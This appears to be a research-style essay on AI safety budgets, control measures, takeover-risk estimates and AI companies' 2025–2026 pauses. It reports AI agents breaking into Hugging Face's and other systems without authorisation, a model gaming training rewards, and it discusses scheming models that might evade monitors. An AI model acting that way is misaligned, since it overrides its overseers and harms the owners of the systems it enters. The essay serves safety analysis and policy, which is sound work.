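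### What a cheaper technique is worth

Suppose researchers make C cheaper without making it less effective. The next table gives the largest possible cut in risk for each budget.

| Safety budget | C costs 15% | C costs 10% | C costs 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 28% | 50% |
| 10% | 28% | 50% | 64% |
| 15% | 50% | 64% | 64% |
| 20% | 64% | 64% | 64% |

For the developer with a budget of 5, cutting C's cost from 15 to 5 raises the reduction in risk from 28% to 50%. Cutting it only to 10 changes nothing, because C is still over budget. A researcher who stopped there would not have helped this developer, despite getting halfway to bringing C within budget.

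The developer with a budget of 15 gains sooner. It can add A to C once C's cost falls to 14, and it can use all three techniques once the cost falls to 10. The developer with a budget of 20 already uses all three, so lowering C's cost makes it faster but no safer. Real developers might also respond to better safety techniques by taking more risk, a possibility that *notes on risk compensation* explores.

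Researchers therefore need some idea of developers' budgets before they decide what to work on. If they don't know the budgets, they can average over the possibilities. Suppose half of all developers have a budget of 5 and half have a budget of 15, and each group is responsible for the same amount of risk. In this example, lowering the cost of C, the expensive technique, helps more than improving A, the cheap one. Bringing C's cost down to 10 raises the average risk reduction by 7 points, and bringing it down to 5 raises it by 18. Doubling A's effectiveness raises it by only 4, because the developers with the larger budget don't use A.

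Small improvements can also be useful together even when each is useless alone. Suppose prices are back at their original levels, except that B's cost falls from 4 to 3. The developer with a budget of 5 then has 1 left over and nothing to spend it on. Or suppose B still costs 4, but someone invents a technique that costs 1 and cuts risk by 5%. The developer can't afford it alongside A and B. If both things happen, the developer can afford A, B and the new technique, which together cut risk by about 32%. Testing either improvement alone would have shown no gain in safety for this developer.

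An expensive technique might also fit a small budget if the company uses it only where the danger is greatest. In an example from *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, a safeguard that makes an action 100 times as expensive raises the total bill by about 10% when it is applied to one action in a thousand. The post suggests reserving such safeguards for critical work, like developing the next frontier model, and arranging the company's processes so that few actions are critical. Many companies already handle payments this way, letting only a few trusted employees pay from the bank account and having everyone else send them requests.

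How well this works depends on how the risk is spread. Suppose a third of the company's work accounts for nine tenths of the risk that C could remove. Using C only there would cut risk by 45% for 5% of speed, far better than A and B together. If the risk is spread evenly, giving up the same 5% would cut risk by only about 17%, and the company should stay with A and B. The post says risk could be too widely spread for the idea to work, but its author doesn't expect this. The idea would also depend heavily on whether staff could tell in advance which actions were critical.

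### Techniques that fail together

So far each technique has removed the same fraction of the risk whatever else the developer was using, but real techniques often overlap. If the weekly review (A) catches only problems that the monitor (B) would have caught anyway, the two together cut risk by 20%, not 28%, and adding A to B reduces speed by 1% without reducing risk any further.

Together, the three techniques could cut the risk by anywhere from 50% to 80%. The cut is 50% if C prevents everything that A and B prevent, and 80% if the three prevent entirely different catastrophes, because their separate cuts then add up. The 64% in the table assumes that each technique works equally well on the risk that the others leave behind. Researchers can't tell which figure is right by testing each technique separately. They have to test the techniques together, on the same set of attempted failures.

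The error from assuming that techniques fail independently grows with the number of techniques. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes ten safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing and each enough on its own to prevent a disaster. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, it is still 10%. Real cases fall between these extremes, but even a 1% chance of a condition that defeats all ten would make disaster a hundred million times more likely than the independent calculation suggests.

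Skill at hacking could be such a condition. A commenter on Shlegeris's post worried that many monitors and other control techniques are open to attack, so that a model good at hacking could remove much of the protection they give.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might make a technique fail. They found nearly the same weaknesses in the three cheap techniques: reinforcement learning from human feedback, a variant in which an AI system gives the feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three could fail if capabilities advance too far or too suddenly, if a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. They could also fail if later training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave generally,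 or if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

Two expensive techniques avoid most of these weaknesses. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. The other is iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems and uses the results to train a stronger system. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies would pay for either but suggest that publicly funded projects might.

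They also point to AI debate and representation engineering as a cheaper combination. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Each technique has a moderate cost, and by their analysis each covers most of the other's weaknesses, though both could fail if good behaviour doesn't carry over to new situations.

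Their classification rests on judgement rather than experiments, and they call it exploratory. It also isn't entirely consistent, since they list iterated amplification in their summary table as having no problems with deception or with collusion between AI systems, but warn in the text that it may be prone to both. The similarity among the low-overhead techniques is easier to believe, because all three adjust a model in much the same way after its main training.

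If techniques that use little of the budget do tend to fail together, a developer that adopts several of them will be less safe than the multiplication suggests. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with different weaknesses, even if it fails more often. In the example, suppose the developer already uses B and has 1 unit of its budget left. Adding A, which overlaps with B completely, leaves the reduction in risk at 20%. Adding a technique that cuts risk by only 6%, but independently of B, raises the reduction to about 25%.

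### What enlarges the budget

How an advocate can enlarge the budget depends on why the developer has one. Shlegeris's clearest case of limited political will is a negotiation between a company and its employees. Valuable staff can threaten, perhaps implicitly, to leave, and the company responds with concessions up to a total budget. The staff choose the concessions, so they can ask for whatever they think reduces risk most. Because they work there, they can also see whether the company keeps its promises. In the example, a group with enough influence to win concessions that reduce speed by 5% should ask for A and B. If more colleagues join and the company will accept a 15% reduction, they should ask for C instead.

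An advocate doesn't need to pressure a rushed reasonable developer, since they already want the same thing. The developer's budget depends on how much harm it expects from moving more slowly.

Making an AI more capable enlarges the safety budget, provided that extra capability brings diminishing returns. Suppose the chance that somebody else causes a catastrophe is 20% divided by v, where v is the developer's rate of progress compared with today's. Doubling the rate lowers this inaction risk from 20% to 10%, and doubling it again lowers the risk only to 5%.

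Suppose a technique would lower the risk from the developer's own AI from 10% to 8%. At today's rate of progress, the developer would accept a slowdown of up to 8% to use it. Without the technique, the chance of avoiding any catastrophe is 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%. With the technique and an 8% slowdown, inaction risk rises from 20% to 20/0.92 = 21.7%, and the chance of avoiding any catastrophe is 0.92 × 0.783, which is also 72%. If the developer's rate of progress had doubled, it would accept a slowdown of about 16% by the same calculation.

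Shlegeris expects the effect to be weaker in practice, because advances spread to other companies through products, new hires, conversations and hacking. If rivals also doubled their rate of progress, the developer in the example would be no further ahead than before, and the most it would accept would fall back to 8%.

The example also assumes that a more capable developer's AI is no more dangerous, which may be false. *Safety tax functions* examines how much safety is needed at each level of capability. Some problems have one clean solution, but others resemble computer security, where new technology keeps creating new ways to attack. If the dangers of AI are like that, the developer may need its larger budget just to stay as safe as it was.

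Economic models of AI races give mixed support to the idea of helping a developer become more powerful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models competing developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. A large enough subsidy to one of them can bring the chance of disaster arbitrarily close to zero. The effect of a smaller subsidy depends on who receives it. If one developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its competitors do, subsidising that developer is typically better for safety than subsidising the competitors, but if it is only somewhat more cautious, subsidising it often makes everyone less safe.

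Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on how dangerous AGI is depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. A company that claims its growth will make it safer therefore needs to support that claim with facts about its rivals and its own caution.

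Shlegeris also concludes that evidence about a risk improves the tradeoff, even if no technique becomes more effective or slows the developer less. Suppose a developer builds a series of models, and one in four carries all of the risk. If the developer can't tell which, it might use A and B on every model, giving up 5% of its speed and cutting risk by 28%. If a test identifies the dangerous models, the developer can use all three techniques on those and none on the rest. It then loses 20% of its speed on a quarter of the models, so the average loss is still 5%, but risk falls by 64%.

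No real test would be perfect. If the test never raised false alarms, it would have to catch at least 44% of the dangerous models to match A and B on safety, though the developer would also avoid losing speed on every model the test cleared.

Shlegeris gives the probability of scheming as an example. A developer that learns its model is probably scheming can accept more inaction risk to protect itself, and one that learns the opposite can move faster. The check from the discussion of usefulness was worthwhile only if the chance of scheming was above about 12%. If a developer thinks the chance is equally likely to be 2% or 38%, its overall estimate is 20%. Without further evidence it adopts the check, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 72.7%. If it could find out which figure was right, it would use the check only at 38%, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe would average 73.1%.

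### When a larger budget does harm

A commenter on LessWrong argued against enlarging a reasonable developer's budget. Such a developer weighs action risk against inaction risk exactly as the advocate would, so it already spends the right amount on safety. The advocate should still want better techniques, but a larger budget would push the developer into trades that make catastrophe more likely overall.

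In the capability example, the developer at today's rate of progress would accept a slowdown of up to 8% to cut the risk from its own AI from 10% to 8%. Suppose campaigners persuade it to accept 12%. Its own AI still becomes safer, but inaction risk rises to 22.7%, so the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe falls from 72% to about 71%.

The same commenter answered the objection. Advocates have reason to ask for more safety because real AI companies aren't perfectly reasonable and create too much action risk. To make this precise, the commenter imagined a company that maximises some utility function U, and then changed its goal slightly to

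U + ε × (safety + usefulness)

Here ε is a small positive number, safety means action risk avoided, and usefulness means inaction risk avoided. The company now cares slightly more about both kinds of catastrophe. The commenter expected most of the improvement to come from lower action risk, and thought inaction risk might rise. If so, the company had been moving too fast.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) supports this answer with a model of three competing companies, each deciding how much compute to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, so a company that speeds up bears only part of the danger it adds, while improving its own chance of winning a commercial prize. The companies therefore race through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to serve their joint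 interests would stretch the period to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%. That rule leaves out losses to everyone outside the companies, so a rule that counted those losses might be stricter.

Gan chose the inputs so that the companies would race, setting the attraction of the prize at the level that makes them spend half their compute on capability research. The result shows how companies acting in their own interest could create far too much risk, but not that today's companies do. It also suggests that enlarging one company's safety budget achieves much less than enlarging everyone's, because when one of Gan's companies slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way.

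Better safety techniques may not be enough to stop a race either. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can each develop AI at any speed from a complete pause to a maximum. The level of capability that counts as safe rises steadily, for example because alignment research advances. Even if that level rises almost as fast as the firms can develop AI, both firms racing is still an equilibrium, meaning that neither would gain by slowing down alone. Racing becomes less likely if the firms take into account the losses to the rest of society. So in this model, faster safety research can't fully replace a change in what the firms are willing to give up.

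The commenter acknowledged that a developer could also be too cautious. It might one day insist on keeping people in charge of work that AI systems could do faster and safely enough, while less careful rivals caught up. If handing the work over sooner would lower inaction risk by more than it raised action risk, an advocate should want that developer to give up less speed for safety.

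## How much cost companies are expected to accept

Researchers who want to make a technique fit a company's safety budget have to guess how large that budget will be. Outsiders can rarely observe it, and it could change within weeks if a rival caught up or an accident frightened the public. Many of the most detailed guesses, including percentages and lead times, are the personal judgements of Shlegeris and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt.

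### Four levels of caution

In January 2025 Shlegeris described four regimes that differ in how much a developer will do about misalignment. The most careful is the safety case regime, in which developers are so cautious that AI would pose very little risk overall if they all behaved this way. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low.

Shlegeris usually takes this to mean that a developer wants its AI systems to have less than a 1% chance of escaping in their first year of deployment, and less than a 5% chance if the model is trying hard to get around the safety measures. If only a model that tries can escape, the two limits agree when there is a 20% chance that it is trying, since 20% of 5% is 1%. If that chance is higher than 20%, the developer needs better safeguards to meet the 1% limit than to meet the 5% limit.

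A rushed reasonable developer is in too much of a hurry to apply safety measures carefully or err on the side of caution. A rushed unreasonable developer is bad at applying them and unwilling to put in much effort.

In the last regime, existential war, the developer's side is fighting an enemy, which could be a hostile nation or a group of AI systems, and the developer considers defeat as bad as an AI takeover. Suppose this side has a 40% chance of losing, and a risky new AI system would cut that to 20% but bring a 15% chance of takeover. Using the system raises the chance of avoiding both disasters from 60% to 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%, so the developer should use it. In peacetime, when the developer has little to fear from anyone else, a 15% chance of takeover would be a strong reason not to use the system.

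Shlegeris expects competition to keep most developers out of the safety case regime, though he thinks its standard is a useful one to consider.

### Whether companies could meet the strictest standard

Greenblatt argued, also in January 2025, that AI companies probably won't meet such a standard if very powerful AI arrives soon. He thought that if, within four years, companies built the first AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually any remote job, they had less than a 20% chance of producing high-assurance safety cases. By these he meant auditable arguments that a company's AI had less than a 0.25% chance, over the company's lifetime, of causing an existential catastrophe, which would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. He chose 0.25% as roughly the risk at which a developer under no outside pressure could reasonably stop waiting for more safety, given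 that people also die while the world waits for advanced AI.

Security is one obstacle, because thieves who copied a model could run it without the company's safeguards. To prevent this, the company would have to withstand top-priority attacks by the world's most capable state hackers. Greenblatt thought no company was likely to manage this within four years, especially without a crippling loss of productivity.

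The other obstacle is scheming. He gave a probability of about 15% to an unusually hopeful case in which the evidence would lower his estimate of the chance of scheming to about 3%. Getting from there to the 0.25% limit would take a further twelvefold reduction in risk, perhaps from control measures that would stop a scheming model from doing harm. A tenfold reduction would still leave the risk over the limit, at 0.3%, and he saw about a 40% chance that control could not achieve even that unless the company accepted costs that left it unable to compete.

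A company's AI could also be safe without anyone being able to show it. Suppose experts think there is an 80% chance that the model isn't scheming. They might remain just as unsure if it isn't scheming as if it is, so the chance that they find out it isn't and are reassured could be lower than 80%.

AI systems could speed up safety research. In an optimistic calculation by Greenblatt, a company spends one year with AI that makes the research three times as fast and another with AI that makes it ten times as fast. After losing half the benefit to delays and safety measures, the company gains about six extra years' worth of research. But about five of those years come from the second year's AI, and the company would need strong evidence that this AI wasn't sabotaging the research.

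He expected companies without a safety case to carry on, because producing one would mean pausing for many years, and they would lose their place among the leading developers. He often wouldn't want a relatively responsible company to pause, since it could use its AI to reduce the danger from the others. He thought even a company that believed it was imposing a 5% risk of existential catastrophe each year would probably continue. If the leaders believed the risk was above 50%, he thought at least some companies would stop.

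Supporters of safety cases have other reasons for wanting them. Joshua Clymer, a researcher who works on them, expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. Thinking about safety cases led him to consider failures too rare to show up in tests but common enough to happen once a model is widely used. Buhl and colleagues, who argue for their use in regulation, think safety cases are more flexible than detailed government rules and rightly leave it to the developer to show that its system is safe. They acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics say they can give false assurance.

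Clymer also thinks that, with a couple of years of careful research, developers might be more than 95% confident that a superintelligence was safe. They would start with an AI system they had good reason to trust with a limited range of tasks. If those tasks included building a somewhat more capable system and making sure it was safe, the new system could do the same for the next one, and so on up to superintelligence. Each step would have to be very reliable. If there were ten steps and each had an independent 99% chance of going well, all ten would go well only about 90% of the time.

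Clymer's optimism is mostly compatible with Greenblatt's pessimism, because 95% confidence leaves a 5% risk, which is twenty times Greenblatt's limit. Clymer doesn't expect companies to offer high assurance against extinction from superhuman AI for at least five years. For now, both prefer risk reports, in which a company describes the dangers it has found. Greenblatt worries that asking researchers to write a safety case puts them in the position of arguing that a model is safe.

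### Ten concerned employees

Shlegeris thinks researchers should plan more for companies that will do very little. In his scenario, ten worried employees have little compute or influence at their company. The company talks about AI risk in general terms but doesn't take misalignment seriously, perhaps especially scheming.

Like many startups, the company lets people work on what they think needs doing, so the ten have some freedom. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's compute. But leaving them alone has to be easier for the company than firing them, and it will drop any of their measures that makes someone else's work harder. Anything other teams have to use must therefore be very simple, though the ten can make their own tools as complicated as they like.

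The ten could spend their time gathering evidence of danger, which might persuade the company to do more. They could also implement safety measures, or do alignment research aimed at producing a model that people can trust with as much of the later work as possible. One commenter doubted that gathering evidence would go well, since an irresponsible company might block the research or stop the ten from publishing it. The commenter added that the company might ignore evidence from elsewhere.

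Shlegeris thought that ten thoughtful people at the careless company could reduce the risk substantially. Most people who worry about these risks will work elsewhere, so he also wanted outsiders to develop techniques that the ten could use. If the careless company is well ahead of everyone, more responsible companies should perhaps focus on safety research that it can adopt. If it is one of several companies that are about equally advanced, the ten should focus on preventing a disaster at their own company and leave public research to people at the others.

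He found a situation like this "scarily plausible". If many companies deploy powerful AI at once, it seems likely that at least some will be this careless.

### A working test of "cheap"

Shlegeris asked for two things, a small compute budget and low compliance overhead. In practice a team that wanted to know whether a technique was cheap enough for the ten would have to ask about four:

- How much of the company's compute does it use? A few per cent is the most the ten could hope for.
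- How much extra work does it make for other teams? It should be close to none.
- How long does it delay a training run or a release? The ten have no authority to delay either.
- Can one small team build it, run it and keep it working without much help?

A technique can do well on one question and fail another. The table shows the test applied to three measures a safety team might propose.

| Measure | Compute | Other teams' work | Delay | Can one team handle it? |
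|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second model reads what AI agents did, after the fact | Depends on how much it reads | Little, once the team has access to the records | None | Mostly |
| A person approves every risky command | Almost none | Hours each week | Minutes or hours each time | No |
| Testers get two weeks with each new model before other staff do | Modest | Researchers go without the model | Two weeks per model | The tests, but not the wait |

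Approvals use the least compute but would probably be dropped first. Reading the records afterwards comes closest to being acceptable, but a review the next morning can't prevent serious damage a model has already done, so the ten would give up some protection to keep overhead low. Shlegeris has since raised his own doubts about relying on low-overhead measures.

### How much could the ten do?

Several commenters, including the one with experience at Google, whom others call Rohin, thought Shlegeris had overestimated what the ten could achieve. Another commenter agreed with Rohin that useful measures nearly always disrupt someone's workflow. This commenter explained that engineers tend to get a system just about working and then move on, so anyone who wants to change it later has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it.

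One reply was that Rohin was generalizing too much from Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most, and that the ten would mainly work on AI the company used internally. Rohin thought his exception, monitoring after the fact, would be easier to introduce if the same analysis also produced other information the company wanted. For example, a tool that finds agents misbehaving might also find agents wasting compute, which would give the engineers who run the agents a reason to keep it.

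They also disagreed about compute. A commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to raise his figure explained that ten people among about 1,000 researchers would get 1% of the compute if the company divided it by headcount. The ten might get 3%, because some of what they wanted, such as monitoring internal use or adapting a model to give forecasts and advice, would look sensible even to colleagues who didn't share their worries.

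Rohin also started from 1% but lowered it to about 0.3%, because safety teams need less compute than teams building more capable models and the company would presumably value their work less. He thought an especially well-chosen group might get 1%. Another commenter called 3% a huge amount, probably more than OpenAI had once promised its team for aligning superintelligence.

The difference could determine how much the ten can monitor. Suppose the company uses a fifth of its compute to run AI agents for its own staff, and a monitoring model needs 5% as much compute as the agents it reads. Monitoring all the agents' work would then take 1% of the company's compute. With 3%, the ten could do that and have 2% left for research. With 0.3%, they could monitor less than a third of the work even if they did no research, so they would have to choose the riskiest parts or use a smaller monitor. Rohin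 didn't think his objection depended on the compute figure, because he believed people could do useful safety work with 0.3%.

He was more concerned about who the ten would be, since he doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would accomplish much. One person who replied agreed that some of them would need unusual determination and political skill, which only a few safety researchers have.

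The ten would also need information from the rest of the company. The commenter who raised the problem of restricted information thought a company might choose to restrict it. Rohin replied that information flows badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people unless the organisation works to prevent this. If he is right, the ten would have trouble getting information even at a company that didn't choose to restrict it, which would make the fourth question in the test harder to pass than it looks.

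The commenter also worried that managers might decide that people concerned about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them. Another worry was that AI might automate so much of the work that the leaders could run their most important project with a few trusted people, and the ten might not know it existed.

### Plans A to E

A company's budget also depends on what governments and rivals do. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out five plans, each suited to a different amount of political will. The plans with more political will also have more lead time, which is how long a developer can spend on safety before its nearest rival catches up.

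| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time or resources for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead for its developers | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months of its own lead |
| D | A small team inside the company | A limited amount of compute |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

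Plan D resembles the situation of Shlegeris's ten employees. Under Plan E, the main task is to increase political will, because almost no one could use a better technique.

Greenblatt estimated the chance of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are his judgements, and a reader who thinks scheming is unlikely would put both much lower. The extra time alone can't explain the gap, because a world whose governments agree to slow AI down for ten years would probably also have better security, more safety research and more people checking the companies' work.

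He concluded that people should mostly work on improving Plans C and D, because those plans have people who would use a better technique but lack the time or resources to do everything they would like. Takeover risk is highest under Plan E, but almost nobody would use the technique there. If somebody did use it, a technique that removed a tenth of the risk would lower it by 7.5 percentage points under Plan E, compared with 0.7 under Plan A.

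*AI 2040 Plan A* (AI Futures Project, July 2026) gives a detailed version of Plan A, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents this scenario as a recommendation rather than a forecast.

Even governments that cooperate this closely would have limited time. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives several reasons to use the delay within a decade or two. The agreement might collapse, as arms control treaties have. The project assumes that inspectors could trace about 98.5% of existing AI chips, and calculates that if a government hid the other 1.5% and used them in secret, it would need somewhat more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving, until people could train dangerous AI on hardware too small for inspectors to find.

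The same document lists dangers that advanced AI might help with, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. A longer delay means the world has to face more of these without that help. This is also inaction risk, but it comes from other dangers rather than from a rival developer.

### Spending a lead of a few months

Under Plan C, every delay uses up some of the same lead. The 5% slowdown from the check in the earlier example adds about 19 days to a year's work, which is nearly a third of a two-month lead but only about 7% of a nine-month one. If the company also holds up a release for two weeks of tests, the two delays together use up more than half of a two-month lead. The leading company under Plan C may therefore reasonably accept a technique that delays it by two weeks, though a small team under Plan D couldn't impose it at all.

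Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project wrote a roadmap in 2026 for a company in this position. It accompanies the project's scenario, *AI 2040 Plan A*, but they wrote it from a Plan C perspective, with much less lead time. They assume that the leading company is willing to slow down for several months, as mentioned earlier, and that a competitor will overtake it within 1 to 12 months if it stops. They also assume that the company's leaders lean towards pressing on and will accept a large risk to win.

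Their main advice about lead time is to save most of it for later. The company should keep making its models more capable until they could, if aligned, take over both AI research and safety research, and then pause. A month's pause at that point produces more safety research than an earlier one would, because AI systems do much of the work. In one estimate, they assume that if AI speeds up AI research labour by a factor of s, it speeds up safety research by s^0.6. A month's pause then yields about 3^0.6 = 1.9 months' worth of safety research when AI research labour is three times as fast, and about 5.1 months' worth when it is fifteen times as fast.

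During the pause, people and AI systems would work on making the models trustworthy enough for a handoff, in which AI takes over the development of its successors and the strategic decisions that go with it. The company shouldn't use up its entire lead before the handoff, because the AI systems will also need time to work safely afterward.

Waiting is also risky because the company is relying on control measures to contain increasingly capable models that may be scheming. If those measures fail before the planned pause, the company loses the chance to use the time it saved. Greenblatt and Larsen acknowledge this but think overall risk is probably lowest if the company accepts some danger earlier to have more time for the handoff. They would pause sooner if the company had an unusually large lead.

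A pause can also reduce a company's lead by less time than the pause lasts. Suppose a rival makes most of its progress by stealing the leader's models and algorithms. If the leader slows down, the rival has less to steal and slows down too, so the leader keeps most of its advantage. Greenblatt and Larsen suggest that the leader could then slow to the pace the rival would manage without stealing. But it would be odd to count poor security as an asset, since the rival could also steal a model just before the pause and continue from there.

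The company can also try to gain time. For example, its AI systems might help design ways to verify an international agreement, or produce demonstrations of danger that make governments more willing to slow everyone down. If that worked, the company could move from Plan C towards Plan B or even Plan A, and have years instead of months.

Greenblatt and Larsen describe the roadmap as a rough draft and don't expect companies to follow it. They think companies will probably increase their models' capabilities too quickly and then, out of a misplaced wish to keep people involved, delay a deliberate handoff until people can no longer follow what the AI is doing. They say a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows the roadmap, because a lead of a few months isn't enough to make the company confident that its AI is safe.

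Greenblatt and Larsen also consider a company that gives up its entire lead. It would stop making its models more capable, let its rivals pass it, and put all its resources into safety research that those rivals could use. This would show governments and competitors that the company took the danger seriously, though the rivals might not apply the research well. Greenblatt and Larsen think it is quite plausible that this will seem the obviously right choice in hindsight, but very unlikely that a company would make it, because chief executives will push hard to stay ahead.

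## What costs companies have accepted

In 2025, Shlegeris and Greenblatt mostly had to guess how much AI companies would give up for safety. By the end of 2026, there was a record to compare with their guesses. OpenAI had reportedly broken one promise that required a large sacrifice, and Anthropic had withdrawn another, but both companies had also delayed training for weeks.

### Two promises

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Cofounder Ilya Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, who described the three alignment taxes. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

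OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, in May 2024, when both leaders resigned. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI's leaders reviewed compute budgets every quarter and routinely refused the team's requests for more between reviews. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to him, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute.

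Most sources thought the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, who soon returned. The team then had nobody with enough influence to argue for its share. One source said the trouble had begun earlier.

The promise was also vague. According to one source, OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. The promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's compute grew tenfold over the four years, the promised amount would be only 2% of the total by the end. That may be why a commenter on *Ten people on the inside* thought 3% of a company's compute was probably more than OpenAI had promised.

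daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a New Yorker investigation that put the team's real share at 1–2%. This figure is second-hand. If it is right, a team with famous leaders and a public promise got about as much as commenters expected for ten employees with neither.

Anthropic's promise was potentially much more expensive. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. The commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. Version 3.0 of the policy, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment.

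In its place, Anthropic publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, accepts his logic but points out that nobody forced the company to change its mind. The old promise was less firm than it sounded, because Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

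Semafor reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A rushed reasonable developer might set the same condition, but Anthropic judges for itself how close its rivals are. The old promise could also have required a delay of any length. A company that refuses to promise that in advance may still accept a delay of a few weeks when the time comes.

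### Anthropic's costs before July

Anthropic accepted a small delay in the same month. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff noticed that a model called Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards in training without doing its tasks properly. They threw away three days of training and started again from an earlier version of the model.

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, for about a month. It had been adding environments faster than its staff could check them, and some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's chain of thought, which might teach the model to hide its reasoning. During the freeze, staff found faults in more than 10% of the environments and removed the faulty ones until they were fixed.

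Anthropic also began a company-wide effort in April to protect its systems from attack. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, some researchers left model training to help, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. If the engineers were away for two or three months, the company gave up 25 to 38 person-years of product work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covers both this effort and the later pauses that followed incidents in July.

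Some of this work probably doesn't count as a loss of effective serial speed, because it would have made sense even if Anthropic had ignored the risk of catastrophe. A company that cared only about profit would still want to stop thieves from copying its models and to fix faulty training environments, which make its product worse. Anthropic hasn't said how much of the work this is true of.

Anthropic's longest claimed delay also began in February. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* cites an October post by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who wrote that it had held back Mythos until June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. That would fit the 2 to 9 months in Greenblatt's Plan C. However, Amodei made the claim months afterwards, and outsiders can't easily check how far ahead Anthropic was or when it would otherwise have released the model.

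### After the July incidents

In early June, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately decide the rules for AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's view, published the same week, that the world should have the option to slow or pause development. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its work without waiting for a government to decide.

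OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that immediately after the break-in, the company halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then decided case by case which runs could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

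OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. It restarted on 28 August with new safety and security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI doesn't say when the hold began, but if it began within a week or so of the break-in, it lasted about six weeks.

OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much inference compute as the monitored models use. In the earlier example of the ten concerned employees, monitoring took only 5% as much compute as the agents it covered. If a company's agents use a fifth of its compute, monitoring them at the 20% rate would take 4% of the total, more than the 3% that Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten employees having. Monitoring also continues to use compute after a pause ends.

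OpenAI was also worried about Astra, a model in development that had not been involved in the break-in, because early tests suggested it might be able to attack well-protected computer systems without human help. On 7 August the company said it was slowing Astra's release. Axios thought this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models because of such abilities.

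The delay was probably short. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, which was less than four weeks after it announced the slowdown. The original release date was never clear, so outsiders can't work out how much time OpenAI gave up. Astra will also be less useful to some customers for as long as the safeguards remain. OpenAI restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities and warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

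OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests, and it found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It paused external tests of unreleased models' hacking ability and briefly paused its internal tests. It also stopped reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments for several weeks. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, although some environments still awaited human review.

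Fortune (2026) compared the two responses and found that both companies had built monitors that could lead to a run being stopped. Anthropic's monitor itself blocks the action and ends the task, while at OpenAI the activity must pause if staff don't resolve an alert within 30 minutes.

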